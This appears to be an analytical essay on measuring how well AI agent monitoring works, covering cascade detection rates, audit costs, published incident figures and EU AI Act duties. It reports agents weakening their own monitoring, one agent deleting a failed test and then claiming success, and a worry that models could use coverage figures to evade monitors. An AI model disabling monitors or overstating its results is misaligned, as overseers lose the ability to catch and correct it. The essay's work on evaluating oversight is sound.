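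Reading the records after an incident takes a lot of compute at short notice. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million fragments from a message board. METR's small team used AI to read them and spent roughly $400,000, or about $300 per transcript. The team repeatedly asked OpenAI to raise METR's limit, which went from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. A company with no spare capacity would have to take that much compute from its agents or delay the investigation.

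### The overhead and the four layers

In August, OpenAI said that a new monitoring system for its riskiest work adds about 20% to the compute used by that work. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that the company will not charge customers for the monitoring. If the monitored work used half of OpenAI's compute, the overhead for the whole company would be about 10%. OpenAI also paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened and tested its research systems. This resembles the fail-closed rule for payments, in which work waits until the check is ready.

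An outsider would need to see how much monitoring continues at peak load to know whether compute is reserved for it. An average overhead of 20% is not enough to show this.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, published on 29 October 2026, describes four layers of monitoring. Probes read the model's activations at every token it generates. Suspicious cases then go to a model reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, and people respond to what remains. OpenAI also takes a random 5% sample, which can reveal cases that the probes miss.

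Each layer of a cascade can discard real cases along with false alarms. As a hypothetical example, suppose the probes flag 80% of bad sessions and each of the three later layers passes on 90% of the bad sessions it receives. About 58% of bad sessions would then reach a person, apart from any that the random sample finds. A developer therefore needs to measure the whole cascade as well as each layer.

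The sample is best at catching common mistakes. If the probes miss a bad session, it has only a 5% chance of being in the sample, so a single rare, serious incident would probably go undetected.

OpenAI tests the monitoring system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current traffic, and has people try to defeat the monitors. Recorded incidents are realistic, but they include only failures that someone discovered. Audits can find other failures, unless the auditor misses the same things as the monitor.

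Monitoring is also unreliable if an agent can turn it off. *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026) reports that agents have sometimes weakened their own monitoring during routine coding tasks. This is a good reason to keep monitor settings where agents don't have permission to change them.

### Figures from Anthropic and Transluce

Anthropic's published 17% miss rate for Claude Code's two-stage reviewer comes from a small test, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Even this imprecise rate is more informative than a count of alerts, because a company can use it to estimate how many bad actions get through.

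*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a separate Anthropic system that screens conversations for misuse in two stages. The first stage can flag many harmless exchanges without annoying users, because a flag leads to a second check rather than a refusal. The two-stage design, newer models and other improvements together cut the computational overhead by a factor of 5.4 with similar robustness. With that reduction, a check that had added 50% to compute use would add about 9%. The saving applies to conversations, and a long agent session gives a monitor much more to read.

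Transluce looked for misbehaviour in ordinary coding work. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) used a language model to judge 8,600 real sessions from the public SWE-chat collection and from Transluce's own staff. The model checked for agents that overstated their success or weakened monitoring or review without the user's permission. One agent overstated its success by deleting a test it had failed to convert and then reporting that it had converted the tests.

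A case counted as severe if it was blatant and persistent, showed malicious intent or had significant consequences.

| Severe behaviour | Public sessions | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Weakening monitoring or review | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |
| Overselling success | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

The public rates correspond to about 95 and 86 sessions. The gap between the columns has no single obvious explanation, because the two groups of users may have chosen different models, given them different tasks or supervised them differently. Zhang also warns against comparing models, because each worked on a different, non-random set of sessions. The researchers designed the judge mainly to avoid false alarms about severe cases, so it may have missed some severe cases.

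OpenAI's 1,000 moderate alerts would be 0.005% of 20 million sessions, hundreds of times lower than the rates in SWE-chat. But the two monitors apply different definitions of misbehaviour to different work, so these figures can't be used to compare how well the agents behave.

### What published counts leave out

Companies largely choose which incidents to publish. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a voluntary process for disclosing unexpected behaviour, along with six reports from the previous six months. These reports help other developers recognise similar problems, but they can't be used to estimate how often such problems occur because they leave out incidents that OpenAI did not detect or did not publish.

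Better monitoring can also make agents look worse. Suppose 40 incidents occur in each of two years, and the monitor catches half of them in the first year and 90% in the second. A company that published every detected incident would report 20 and then 36, although its agents had not changed. A developer that monitored almost nothing could truthfully report no known incidents.

In the online discussion of OpenAI's system, one reader gave a reason to withhold some details, worrying that a model could use a published coverage figure to judge its chances of avoiding the monitor. The researcher thought it was more important to make monitoring an industry norm, and added that other developers seemed to be doing worse. Outsiders cannot easily check that comparison while developers publish different measures.

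How much outside reviewers can help depends on their access. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report. Such a review can find faults in Anthropic's reasoning but not incidents that Anthropic's monitors missed. Anthropic could redact or veto the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions after minor wording changes. Anthropic has since given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and it cannot veto their reports (*An update on independent evaluators*, October 2026).

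monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, propose that outside evaluators work inside a developer and test specific claims about its monitors. Three of these are that the monitors cover every internal use of agents, that they would detect an agent that went rogue, and that they can be trusted. The first two correspond to traffic coverage and detection rate. The third is a particular concern because, as monika_j and Hobbhahn note, developers often build monitors from their own internal models.

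Even with better access, monitoring is only part of the evidence. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines it with fixed tests and audits that put models under stress. A fixed test has a known number of bad cases, so it gives a detection rate, but a model may behave differently if it recognises the test. Monitoring covers real behaviour but can't give a detection rate, because the number of bad cases is unknown.

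### Numerical targets and the EU's AI Act

Aviation and car standards set numerical targets. Certification guidance for large aircraft applies its limit to each type of failure that could cause a catastrophe. ISO 26262 sets its strictest targets for functions such as steering and braking, where a fault could easily kill someone.

| Rule | What it limits or requires | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance for large aircraft | Each type of catastrophic failure | No more than about one per billion flight hours |
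| ISO 26262, strictest level | Random hardware failures that breach a safety goal | Fewer than one per 100 million hours |
| ISO 26262, strictest level | Share of hardware failures that are harmless alone or covered by a safety mechanism | At least 99% |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk AI | No figure |

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. Providers may use backup systems or fail-safe plans to achieve this resilience, but the article requires neither. Providers must state their system's accuracy in its instructions, but they don't have to reach a particular level.

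The numbers for cars apply to random hardware failures, so the contrast between the two industries is smaller than it looks. Neither industry assigns a failure rate to programming mistakes, and their standards instead require stricter software development and testing as the possible harm increases. Most of an AI agent's mistakes are closer to software faults than to worn-out parts, so regulators could not simply copy the one-in-a-billion figure.

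Other articles of the Act deal with monitoring directly. A high-risk system must record events automatically. The organisation that uses it must monitor its operation and keep the logs for at least six months. The provider must collect data on its performance in use and report serious incidents, usually within 15 days. None of these articles sets a detection rate or requires reserved compute.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts. Separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models have applied since August 2025 and require developers to track and report serious incidents.

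An agent that pays suppliers' bills is probably not high-risk under the Act, so the company would have to set its own targets. It could start with traffic coverage, which it can check by comparing the monitor's records with the bank's list of payments. The detection rate is harder to check, because the company would first need a realistic set of bad bills.
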